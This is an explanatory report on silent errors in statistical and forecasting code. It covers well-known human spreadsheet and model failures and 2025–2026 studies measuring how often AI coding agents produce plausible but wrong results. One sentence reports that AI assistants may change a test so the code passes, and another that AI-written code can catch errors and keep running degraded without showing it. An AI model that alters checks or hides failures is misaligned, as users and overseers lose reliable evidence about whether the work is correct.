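# Checking AI-written code in statistical and forecasting models

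## What silent errors are and why small ones matter

A quantitative model is a set of calculations that turns data and assumptions into numerical estimates, such as next year's tax revenue, the spread of a disease or the return on a new railway line. Most models are written as computer code, and code contains mistakes. Some mistakes stop the program or produce an absurd number, and the analyst fixes them. A silent error is a mistake that lets the code run normally and return a plausible but wrong result. People have always made silent errors, but AI systems now write much of this code. The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, a guide for neuroscientists, says that nearly every scientist uses a language model (an AI system that produces text and code) for some programming. It warns that researchers can easily end up with code they do not understand.

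*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI data analysis system that was asked to place two top-five rankings side by side. The system combined the lists without a rule for pairing their rows, so it matched every entry in one list with every entry in the other. It produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five, with no error message. Anyone who counted the rows would have caught this error, but others are harder to see. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, a 2026 paper on auditing AI data analysis, describes a database query that includes trial accounts although the AI system's written explanation lists them as excluded, and the resulting total looks no different from a correct one.

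### What counts as wrong

To call a result wrong, you need a specification, which is a statement of what the code is supposed to compute. The specification is often spread over several documents. For example, *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance for government analysts, has them record the question and its boundaries in one document, and the methods, inputs and planned checks in another.

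Verification checks that the code computes what was specified, and validation checks that the specified model describes the world well enough for its use. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) makes the same distinction and ties validation to the model's "intended uses", so a traffic model may be good enough for choosing the number of lanes on a road but too crude for setting a toll. Code can pass verification and fail validation if it correctly implements a poor model. The reverse can also happen if two bugs cancel out in the years for which data exist, so that the faulty program fits the historical record fairly well.

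What counts as a model depends partly on the purpose of the definition. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, excludes simple arithmetic such as that found in spreadsheets. A wider definition is more useful for finding silent errors, because mistakes in simple arithmetic can mislead many people. For example, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff left five countries out of a spreadsheet average in a 2010 paper on public debt.

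To verify code by running it, a tester needs a way to tell whether the output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. It might be a hand calculation, a published table or a trusted older program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect as a bottleneck for automated testing. The problem is especially severe for scientific code, since researchers often write a program because they do not know the answer. In the literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), 30% of the studies reported the lack of a usable oracle as a challenge.

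Even with a good oracle, a program's output will rarely match the expected value exactly, because computers round numbers and simulations vary from run to run. A numerical test therefore has a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that still counts as a pass. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names the two mistakes a tester can make: a miss, where a faulty program passes, and a false alarm, where a correct one fails. Widening the tolerance makes false alarms less likely but misses more likely. The right tolerance depends on which errors would be material, meaning large enough to change a decision based on the model.

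### Bugs, assumptions, choices and noise

A model's output can differ from the truth, or from another model's output, for reasons other than bugs. Suppose a city is considering a flood barrier that costs 100 million euros now and prevents some flood damage every year afterwards. Under the specification, the programmer must discount later benefits by dividing a benefit that arrives t years from now by 1.03 to the power t. The benefit-cost ratio is the sum of the discounted benefits divided by the cost. The barrier is worth building if this ratio is above 1.

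Suppose the programmer numbers the years from zero, as Python does with items in a list. The code then divides the first year's benefit by 1 instead of 1.03 and discounts every later benefit by one year too few, so the total is exactly 3% too high. This is a coding bug, and a reader who knows nothing about floods can prove it by comparing the code with the specification.

Finding a wrong assumption takes evidence from outside the code. If the specification holds the number of homes behind the barrier constant while the city is growing, perfect code will still give a poor estimate, and only data on the city will reveal the problem. The 3% discount rate is a disputed modelling choice. An economist who gives more weight to future residents might prefer 1.5% and would get a much larger benefit. No test of the code can settle which rate to use, so the honest course is to report both results. Random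 noise also affects the estimate. If the figure for yearly damage comes from 30 years of records, another 30 years of the same climate would have given a somewhat different average, even if nobody had made a mistake.

The sorting is only as good as the specification. If the city's document had not stated when the first benefit arrives, nobody could tell whether counting from zero was a bug or a choice. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) describes a similar problem in a test of an AI system on questions about European statistics. The first instructions did not state how to label the entries in a ranking or what form the unit should take, so the scoring program marked some answers wrong even though their figures were exactly right. Completing the instructions raised the measured success rate in one part of the experiment by 23.4 percentage points.

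### Why a small bias is worse than it looks

Noise shrinks as data accumulate. Most bugs do not. Take an average of n independent observations, each with standard deviation σ, and suppose a bug shifts the average by a fixed amount b. The estimate then equals the truth plus b plus a random error e, where e has mean zero and variance σ²/n. The squared error is b² + 2be + e². Over many repeated samples the middle term averages to zero, which leaves

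mean squared error = b² + σ²/n.

More data reduces only the second term.

Suppose the code computes the average height of adults, with a standard deviation (σ) of roughly 10 cm, and wrongly drops the decimals from each height in centimetres. Each person loses half a centimetre on average, a bias of 0.05σ. An analyst would normally report a 95% interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is σ/√n and n is the number of people sampled. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. For a normally distributed estimate with a bias of k standard errors, coverage is Φ(1.96 − k) − Φ(−1.96 − k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

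| Observations | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | Share of mean squared error due to bias | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10σ | 0.5 | 20% | 92% |
| 400 | 0.05σ | 1.0 | 50% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.032σ | 1.6 | 71% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.01σ | 5.0 | 96% | 0.1% |

The bug hardly matters with 100 people, but with 10,000 the interval is a tenth as wide and almost never contains the true value. Collecting more data therefore makes the interval less reliable, even though the analyst probably feels more confident.

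The same arithmetic makes the bug hard to find. A tester who tries the code on a small sample with a known average will see a gap of half a standard error and reasonably put it down to chance. The bias from some bugs shrinks as the dataset grows. For example, dividing by n instead of n − 1 when calculating a variance leaves a bias proportional to 1/n. But a wrong unit, a dropped group or a misplaced date usually leaves a bias that stays the same size however much data is added.

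### Compounding and decision thresholds

Whether an error of a given size matters also depends on how the number is used. In a long projection, a small error in the growth rate compounds. An economy that grows by 2.0% a year is 2.21 times its starting size after 40 years; at 2.2% a year it is 2.39 times, about 8% larger. Code could plausibly introduce this error by using the plain average of the yearly growth rates instead of the steady rate that would give the same total growth. The plain average is higher when growth varies from year to year, by about 0.2 percentage points if the yearly rates have a standard deviation of a little over 6 points. The projection is off by only 0.2% after one year and 2% after ten, so a test that compares the first few years with known values, at a tolerance of 1%, would miss the error.

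A small error can also change a decision without growing, if the decision depends on a threshold. Suppose the flood barrier's discounted benefits are 99 million euros. The true benefit-cost ratio is then 0.99, which is below 1, so the city should not build. If the code numbers the years from zero, it calculates benefits of 101.97 million and a ratio of 1.02, and the city builds a barrier that costs more than it saves. If the true ratio were 2.00, the same bug would give 2.06 and the decision would not change.

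So the 3% error matters only for projects whose true ratio lies between about 0.97 and 1, at least where the only decision is whether to build. An agency that puts hundreds of projects through the same code will probably have one in that range eventually, and the bug will always favour approval, whereas random noise would sometimes favour rejection. A test with a 5% tolerance, which might seem strict for a forecast of flood damage, would miss this bug altogether. The Government Analysis Function asks analysts to judge the risk of a model by both the likelihood of an error and its effect, and they can find out the effect only by looking at the decision.

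### How a coding agent works, and what its feedback misses

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. It consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a harness, that carries out the model's instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as an instruction to edit a file or run a program. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer.

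The feedback is mostly ordinary text. A typical example, from UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, is a line reporting that 2 tests failed and 14 passed. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent working on a simple task stops when it judges the work complete or needs more information. When a long conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. These could include a definition in the specification.

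Error messages appear when the computer cannot carry out an instruction, such as when a file is missing or the code uses a name that does not exist. The computer can divide by 1 even if the specification calls for 1.03, so that mistake produces no message. AI-written code may also suppress messages that would otherwise appear. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting such code, describes a tendency for it to catch errors and keep running in a degraded state that the output does not show.

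A failing test is better evidence, but a test fails only if its expected value differs from the faulty output. William Howden wrote in 1981, as quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, that testing requires an "external mechanism" for checking the output. An agent that writes its own tests often has no such mechanism. If it has misread the specification and counts years from zero, it will probably calculate the expected ratio the same way, and the test will pass. The Transmitter adds that AI assistants may write tests that miss the problem of interest, or change a test so that the code passes. The tests can also contain errors. In a codebase written entirely by AI, *Between the Commits* (2026) found 15 coding errors that the agent had corrected before saving its work; eight were in the tests and four in the code itself.

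Necula measured how much it helps to give a model feedback on its failed programs. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote programs to answer 30 questions from European statistics, three times each. In one condition, a program that crashed or printed output in the wrong format went back to the model with a description of the fault, for up to two more attempts. In another, the model got the same number of attempts but saw only the original request again. Each condition ended with 69 exactly right answers out of 90, and roughly one in five of the programs that ran was silently wrong. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a true difference of a dozen points in either direction. The silent errors remained because a plausible wrong number never triggered another attempt in either condition. In the condition with feedback, 20 programs failed at first. After repair all 20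 ran, and 14 gave the right answer. The other six had changed from failures a user would have noticed to silent errors.

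## What past spreadsheet and model errors show

The best-documented silent errors in human-written models led to an official inquiry, a regulator's order or a published correction, so we usually know which step was wrong and often know how someone noticed it. Most of the faulty steps were very simple.

### Wrong ranges and formulas

Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error is probably the best known in economics, but it changed their result less than its fame suggests. Their 2010 paper, "Growth in a Time of Debt", sorted the yearly records of 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP). For 1946 to 2009, average growth was roughly 3% to 4% a year in the three groups with lower debt and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. The US House of Representatives passed a budget plan by the Republican Paul Ryan that cited the paper as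 its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report that they could not reproduce these figures from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, which did not give the exact series, years and methods. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. Its averages covered rows 30 to 44, although the data ran to row 49, so they left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in this period, so only the other three could affect the top group.

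Two decisions by Reinhart and Rogoff mattered more than their spreadsheet error. They left out several early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without saying so. They also averaged each country's growth within the highest-debt group, then gave every country equal weight, however many years it had spent in that group. Herndon and colleagues recalculated the group's growth with different combinations of these steps.

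| Calculation for countries with debt above 90% of GDP | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All data, every country-year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Range slip only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Range slip and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Range slip and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
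| All three and a copying mistake | −0.1% |

The exclusions and the weighting each had a mild effect alone but a drastic one together, because of New Zealand. Its debt was above 90% of GDP in five of the years studied. The exclusions removed four of them, including three with growth above 7%, and left only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. With equal country weights, that single year counted for as much as Britain's 19 years in the group. Someone also copied the −7.6% into the summary sheet as −7.9%, which lowered the average by the last tenth of a point.

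The range slip lowered the average by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on which other steps were applied, out of a total gap of 2.3 points. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the slip, which is clearly a bug, but defended the weighting, which is a modelling choice. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 similar British years may not carry 19 times as much information as one year elsewhere, though they point out that Reinhart and Rogoff never made that argument. A perfect test of the spreadsheet's formulas would have caught the slip within days rather than three years later, but most of the disputed result would have remained.

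A wrong formula affected a measure of risk at the bank JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, the bank's chief investment office changed its model of value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on its worst few days. One step measured how far a rate had moved. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, according to a passage from the bank's report quoted in *The Importance of Excel* (2013).

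Dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average halved every calculated movement. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, for example, the calculation gave 2.0% instead of 3.9%, and both figures look reasonable. Volatility is the standard deviation of such movements, so halving them halves volatility too. The bank's investigators thought the error had probably had this effect and lowered the VaR.

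The bank had a chance to catch the wrong formula. Staff had to run the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets, according to a passage of the report in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The bank's Model Review Group noticed this but approved the model anyway, adding that somebody should automate the process. Nobody did, and the group found the error only after the office's bets had gone bad. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) puts the loss at $6 billion. The bank told regulators that it had reversed the model change by its May 2012 quarterly report, according to a news story reposted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. It is hard to say how much of the loss the formula caused, since traders might have ignored a higher VaR too.

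### Wrong units and scales

AXA Rosenberg was an investment firm that used a computer model to choose shares for its clients, largely without human involvement. One component, the Risk Model, estimated the risks of each share. Another, the Optimizer, weighed those risks against expected earnings and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the Optimizer.

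Some parts of the Risk Model sent their figures as decimals and others as percentages. The Optimizer was supposed to convert the decimals to percentages but failed to convert some of them, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). A risk of 5% could therefore enter the calculation as 0.05 while another 5% risk entered as 5. If the Optimizer squared the risks, as such programs usually do, the unconverted ones would have counted for a ten-thousandth of their proper weight. The error affected the common factor risks, which many shares have in common because they belong to the same industry or country. The Optimizer kept producing portfolios, but with almost no protection against having too much money in one industry.

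The error lasted more than two years, affected over 600 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. Clients complained about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, and the SEC found that the error was partly to blame for both. The firm told them that the cause was market volatility, which was easy to believe in 2008 and 2009. An employee found the error in June 2009, when he compared the next version of the Risk Model with the existing one and got unexpected results.

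Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told the staff who knew to keep quiet and rejected the employee's advice to fix the error at once. The firm corrected it that autumn and told clients in April 2010. Rosenberg never asked for a proper estimate of the error's effect, so at first nobody could say whether it was material. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that investors later won a separate $65 million settlement, and that assets under management fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients withdrew money over the error.

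The firm had tested the new Risk Model and run simulations with it. But it had no independent quality control of the two programmers' code, according to an earlier SEC order summarised in Cadwalader's *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011). Only a small group around Rosenberg had access to the whole model. Testing the Risk Model alone could not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the link between the two components. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes the resulting cases as the agency's first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

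A confusion of units also contributed to the failure of a 2012 competition, run by Britain's Department for Transport, for the contract to operate trains on the West Coast main line. To protect taxpayers if the winner got into trouble, the department asked bidders to promise a loan whose size depended on how risky their bid was. Officials calculated the loans with a tool that colleagues had built for another purpose. Sam Laidlaw's official inquiry, published that December, found that the tool gave results in real terms (at the prices of a fixed year), while the loans had to be in nominal terms (in the money of the day).

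The gap between real and nominal amounts grows with time. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, £100 million at today's prices corresponds to £145 million in 15 years, so a loan calculated in real terms will be much too small for a long contract. Here too the tool's arithmetic could be sound, and the mistake was in how officials read its output. They also treated bidders inconsistently and departed from the tool's figures when they set the final loans. The department announced in August that FirstGroup had won. Virgin, the existing operator, went to court, and officials found the flaws while preparing their defence. The government cancelled the award in October, which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee estimated cost taxpayers at least £50 million. The review that followed led to the first edition of *The AQuA Book*.

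### Lost and faulty data

Public Health England left 15,841 positive Covid tests out of its daily totals between 25 September and 2 October 2020. BBC News traced the loss to a program the agency used to load results from commercial laboratories into Excel templates. The templates were in an old format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so a template was full at around 1,400 cases, and any further cases disappeared.

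The program had worked while case numbers were low. Nobody changed it, but it began to lose data when cases rose, which is when the data mattered most. The totals for the week looked plausible because they were still rising. Comparing the number of cases going in with the number coming out would have revealed the loss on the first day.

People who tested positive got their results, but contact tracers did not receive the missing cases until after the agency found the problem on 2 October. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later compared areas that had lost many cases with areas that had lost few, and estimated that the delay led to roughly 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths. These figures depend on the assumption that the two kinds of area would otherwise have had similar epidemics, but the row limit would still have had a very large effect if the true figures were only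 a fraction of these.

"The economic commitment of climate change", which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* in April 2024, had a problem with its figures for Uzbekistan, though none were missing. They used records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth, and concluded that the world was already committed to a 19% loss of income by mid-century, compared with a world without further climate change. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used their estimates in its scenarios.

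In 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reran the analysis while leaving out one country at a time. Leaving out Uzbekistan cut the loss projected for 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Uzbekistan's regional output data for the late 1990s contained implausibly large swings. A regression minimises squared errors, so an observation ten times as far from the line as a typical one adds a hundred times as much to the total, and a few extreme values can pull the estimate towards them. The code processed the data as intended, so a test of the code alone would have passed.

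The researchers corrected the Uzbek data and changed parts of their method, including how they accounted for similar weather in neighbouring regions. The range for mid-century widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, though its middle moved only a little. They judged these changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025, about 20 months after publication.

### Results that depend on the computer

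The same code, data and instructions can give different answers on different computers. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts to help chemists identify a molecule by comparing its measured magnetic resonance signals with calculated ones. The scripts read pairs of files and matched them by the order in which the computer listed them. Python lists files in whatever order the operating system supplies, and only some systems sort them by name.

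The scripts could combine the energy of one molecular shape with the signals of another on a system that did not sort the files. Philip Williams's group at the University of Hawaii noticed this in 2019 while studying compounds from a cyanobacterium, because the same files gave different results on different computers. One calculated signal varied by a little under one part per million, which can be enough to make a chemist choose the wrong structure from several similar candidates. Sorting the list of files fixed the fault, but it had lasted five years, and chemists had cited the scripts in well over a hundred papers. Many of those results were probably unaffected, because the fault did not occur on systems that sorted the files.

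A difference between runs can also look worse than it is, as happened with CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London. Neil Ferguson's group used the model for a March 2020 report that influenced Britain's first lockdown. Such a simulation draws random numbers, which a programmer can make repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the sequence. After the group released a tidied version of the code that spring, users found that two runs with the same seed could give different results. One fault appeared when the program loaded a simulated population from a file instead of generating a new one.

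Critics called the model unusable. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the report's calculations for CODECHECK, a project in which researchers independently run the code behind published work. His numbers mostly differed from the report's by under 5%, far too little to affect the choice between a lockdown and no lockdown. But rerunning the same code only shows that the program produces the published numbers, so if it contained a wrong formula, Eglen would have reproduced the wrong result.

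### METR's unintended penalty

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, corrected an error in its statistical code in 2026. It publishes an often-quoted measure called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

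To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to each AI model's results on about 230 tasks. The probability that the model succeeds at a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The code should choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising the weighted log-likelihood

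L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over the tasks. S is the share of attempts that succeeded, and w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so that a large family of similar tasks does not dominate.

METR has published time horizons since March 2025. Until 3 March 2026, as METR explains, the code instead maximised

C · L − β², with C = 10.

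The extra term penalises steep curves. Statisticians often add such a term on purpose, because it can stop a model from fitting noise. This is called regularisation. In METR's case the term was a mistake, but the code ran normally and the curves looked sensible.

At the maximum of L, the derivative of L with respect to the slope β is zero. At the maximum of the penalised formula, that derivative is 2β/C. This is positive, so L would still rise if the curve were steeper, and the code's estimate of β is too low.

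The effect on the horizon is less obvious, because the penalty does not contain h. With or without the penalty, setting the derivative with respect to h to zero requires the weighted average of the predicted success rates to equal that of the observed ones. Flattening the curve therefore pivots it around a point in the middle of the data, where its height stays roughly the same. A strong AI model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve is above 50% at that point and crosses 50% further to the right as it flattens. A weak model's curve is below 50% there, so flattening moves the crossing to the left.

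Suppose for simplicity that the curve turns around a single fixed point, and that the penalty lowers the slope from 0.9 to 0.8.

| Invented AI model | Slope β | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: 70% success on 4-hour tasks | 0.9 | 10.3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| | 0.8 | 11.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Weak: 30% success on 2-minute tasks | 0.9 | 47 seconds | 10 seconds |
| | 0.8 | 42 seconds | 7 seconds |

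METR found the same pattern in its real results. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so some published figures were as much as 25% too high. Newer models tend to be stronger, so the error also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

Estimates for the strongest models were affected most because the data constrain their curves least. No task in the collection takes a human more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For a model with a horizon of about 12 hours, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, few tasks are long enough to show where the success rate falls below 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. METR demonstrated this by recalculating the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every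 task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to allow for a few failures on easy tasks.

An error of 25% was also easy to miss. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so the wrong estimates were well inside them. Other defensible ways of fitting the curve change recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, more than the error did. One of these is a form of regularisation that METR tried, which pulls each model's slope towards the average slope of all models instead of towards zero. Predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. The best version gave every model the same slope, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses a shared slope as its baseline. So a reader who saw a penalty term in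 the code could not have known it was wrong without knowing that METR meant to use plain maximum likelihood.

METR raised C from 10 to 100,000 instead of deleting the term, because this was simpler to fit into the existing code. The leftover derivative, 2β/C, is then 10,000 times smaller for the same slope, so the penalty has no practical effect. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with any penalty.

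### How often people make such errors

Famous cases are weak evidence of how common errors are. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected better evidence in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, a review he first published in 1998 and later updated. Auditors who checked spreadsheets in use at companies and public bodies found errors in roughly nine out of ten. Panko concluded that even carefully developed spreadsheets have errors in 1% or more of their formula cells.

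An error rate of 1% per formula is consistent with finding errors in nine out of ten spreadsheets. If each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a spreadsheet with n formulas has no errors with probability 0.99 to the power n. That is 37% for 100 formulas and 5% for 300. Real mistakes are not independent, because people copy formulas along with their mistakes, but a large spreadsheet with no errors would still be unusual. Many of the errors in these audits had little effect on the result, so nine out of ten is not the share of spreadsheets that would mislead somebody.

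For *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues had teams of researchers re-examine 110 articles from leading journals, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. The journals all require authors to share their data and code, and most employ an editor who checks that the code works. The teams could reproduce the published results from the shared data and code in 85% of cases. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting trivial problems such as a missing software package.

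Both results can be true, because faulty code can reproduce a faulty table exactly. Some errors were serious, such as including many duplicated observations or mislabeling the main treatment variable for many or all observations. In other studies, the code used a different statistical model from the one in the article. But not all errors affected the conclusions, and in the teams' reanalyses the median effect was 99% of the published size.

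In 23 cases a team also rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. The results differed from the published ones in 13 of these cases, with minor differences in ten and major differences in three. Teams chose whether to do this, so the rate may not hold for other papers.

Brodeur and colleagues think a quarter is probably too low. Only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and the code that cleaned it, so in the rest an early mistake, such as a lost row or a wrong unit, would already be in the data the teams received. The teams worked for 13 days on average, with large differences between them, and may have missed errors even in the code they could see. If a team had an even chance of noticing that a study contained an error, the true share would be about half. The articles are also a favourable sample, because most journals in these fields do not require authors to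 share code.

### The errors nobody has found

People discovered all the errors in this section, but only under circumstances that don't exist for many models. Herndon and colleagues needed the original spreadsheet. The employee at AXA Rosenberg had a second version of the model for comparison, and Williams's group happened to use more than one kind of computer. In the rail competition, a losing bidder had the money and the motive to sue. The same mistakes in a model with one version, one user and no opponent could easily have gone unnoticed for as long as the model was in use.

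The known cases are therefore a biased sample that probably overrepresents dramatic errors. An error that loses $217 million attracts more attention than one that makes a hundred forecasts 2% too high. People also look harder for mistakes in results that surprise or annoy them, so an error that moves a result towards what everybody expected is less likely to be found. The famous cases don't show that silent errors are usually large, or that somebody usually finds them within a few years.

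The bias also complicates comparisons between people and AI systems. A researcher who plants errors in code, or who knows the right answers in advance, can count how many errors a coding agent misses or makes. For most human work, we know only about the errors that an audit happened to find. A coding agent that made errors in a quarter of its analyses, measured against known answers, might well be more reliable than the economists and political scientists in Brodeur and colleagues' sample, because their error rate is at least a quarter and may be higher.

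## How AI-written analysis code goes wrong

Researchers can count an AI system's silent errors by giving it tasks whose answers they already know, or by redoing its work by hand. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results vary a great deal with the model, the task and how fully the instructions describe the calculation.

### Wrong answers that look normal

Yan and colleagues tested a data agent called DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks (collections of tasks with known answers). The tasks included cleaning tables, training prediction models and answering questions about financial data. Although DS-STAR repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results, 580 runs scored zero. In 405 of those runs, it gave a normal-looking wrong answer without reporting any problem.

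Those 405 runs are 69.8% of the failed runs and 38% of all 1,054 tasks. The agent delivered nothing in 84 runs, so 42% of the answers it did deliver were silently wrong. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero, and an answer with one wrong column can still earn partial credit.

The audit sorted the silent errors into five categories. The most common was wrong scope or selection, where the agent uses the wrong files, rows or period. It affected 17.6% of delivered answers. The second most common, at 12.4%, was wrong transformation, where the agent damages the data while reshaping or combining them, as in the 25-row table. The other three were wrong calculations, outputs that did not fit the request, and data that the agent made up or could not support from its sources.

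Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, an agent whose harness checks many of the model's operations against the data. It refuses to combine two tables of several rows each unless the model gives a rule for pairing them or specifies every combination, so the 25-row merge never runs. RADAR also checks filters. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a search for "United States" finds nothing, and a program that adds up the matching rows may report a total of zero. RADAR rejects the search and shows the model the actual values, but only after listing every value in the column, since a preview of a few rows could miss one.

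RADAR made 289 silent errors on the same tasks, 29% fewer than DS-STAR, and failed to give an answer in 24 cases, compared with 84 for DS-STAR. Some of the improvement came from a more careful search of the source files. With that search but without the checks, RADAR made 377 silent errors.

The checks cut transformation errors from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but cut errors of scope or selection only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is to be expected, because a row count can expose a bad merge, but nothing in a sales table shows whether the person asking meant the calendar year or the financial year. Even with RADAR, 28% of delivered answers were silently wrong.

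### Preparing survey data

Before an analyst can run a regression on a survey, someone has to turn the raw answers into usable variables. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether small AI models can do this. They chose eight models that researchers can run on their own computers, because the rules on personal data often forbid sending it to an AI company. The raw data came from Next Steps, a survey that has followed a group of young people in England from age 14 to 32. Each model had to write R code for 20 tasks, which together produced 102 variables, following instructions that spelled out the logic for each variable. Each model attempted every task three times. The team compared the output, cell by cell, with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared and a colleague had reviewed.

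The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, produced 99.7% of the variables, and 86% of those were correct. Mistral's Ministral 3 14B, the worst of the seven models that produced any output, produced 95% of the variables, but only 55% of those were correct. Counting the columns would have shown almost no difference between the two. Most models could handle sex and body mass index (BMI), which are defined much the same way everywhere. No model ever completed the task on housing tenure, whose categories are specific to the survey.

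Many of the errors concerned the codes for missing answers. When Nixon and colleagues ignored missing values, the share of Gemma's variables that were correct rose to 94%. A wrong code for missing answers also distorted the regressions most. For income at age 32, Ministral's code labelled a set of missing values as 1 instead of −1. An analyst drops people coded −1 but treats 1 as a real income band, so people with no recorded income entered the analysis as if they had one.

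Nixon and colleagues ran six simple regressions on each dataset. Gemma's data gave exactly the correct coefficients in all six. The table shows four of them, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Regression | Correct data and Gemma's data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by ethnicity (White or Black African) | £54 (−6 to 114) | £165 (106 to 224) |
| Income, by paid work at 19 | −£39 (−64 to −12) | £11 (−15 to 36) |
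| Income, by sex | £46 (25 to 67) | £38 (17 to 59) |
| BMI, by sex | −0.68 (−1.02 to −0.33) | −0.66 (−1.01 to −0.31) |

With Ministral's data, an uncertain difference between ethnic groups tripled and became apparently certain, and the coefficient for paid work changed sign. The two BMI regressions left out of the table were unaffected. The harm to a study therefore depends on the variables it uses and is hard to predict from a model's average score.

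The detailed instructions also helped the models considerably. When Nixon and colleagues gave them only the names of the variables and their categories, the best model got 63% of its variables right. Some of the rest were probably reasonable choices that differed from the researchers' own, as with the rankings in Necula's experiment on European statistics.

### Extending a published paper

Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a task closer to ordinary research. He asked it to replicate and extend a 2020 paper he had co-written. The paper used county election results from California, Utah and Washington, and found that sending every voter a postal ballot helped neither party. The agent finished in less than an hour. Graham Straus, a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, then collected the new data and repeated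 the analysis himself. Straus and Hall (2026) describe the outcome in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science*.

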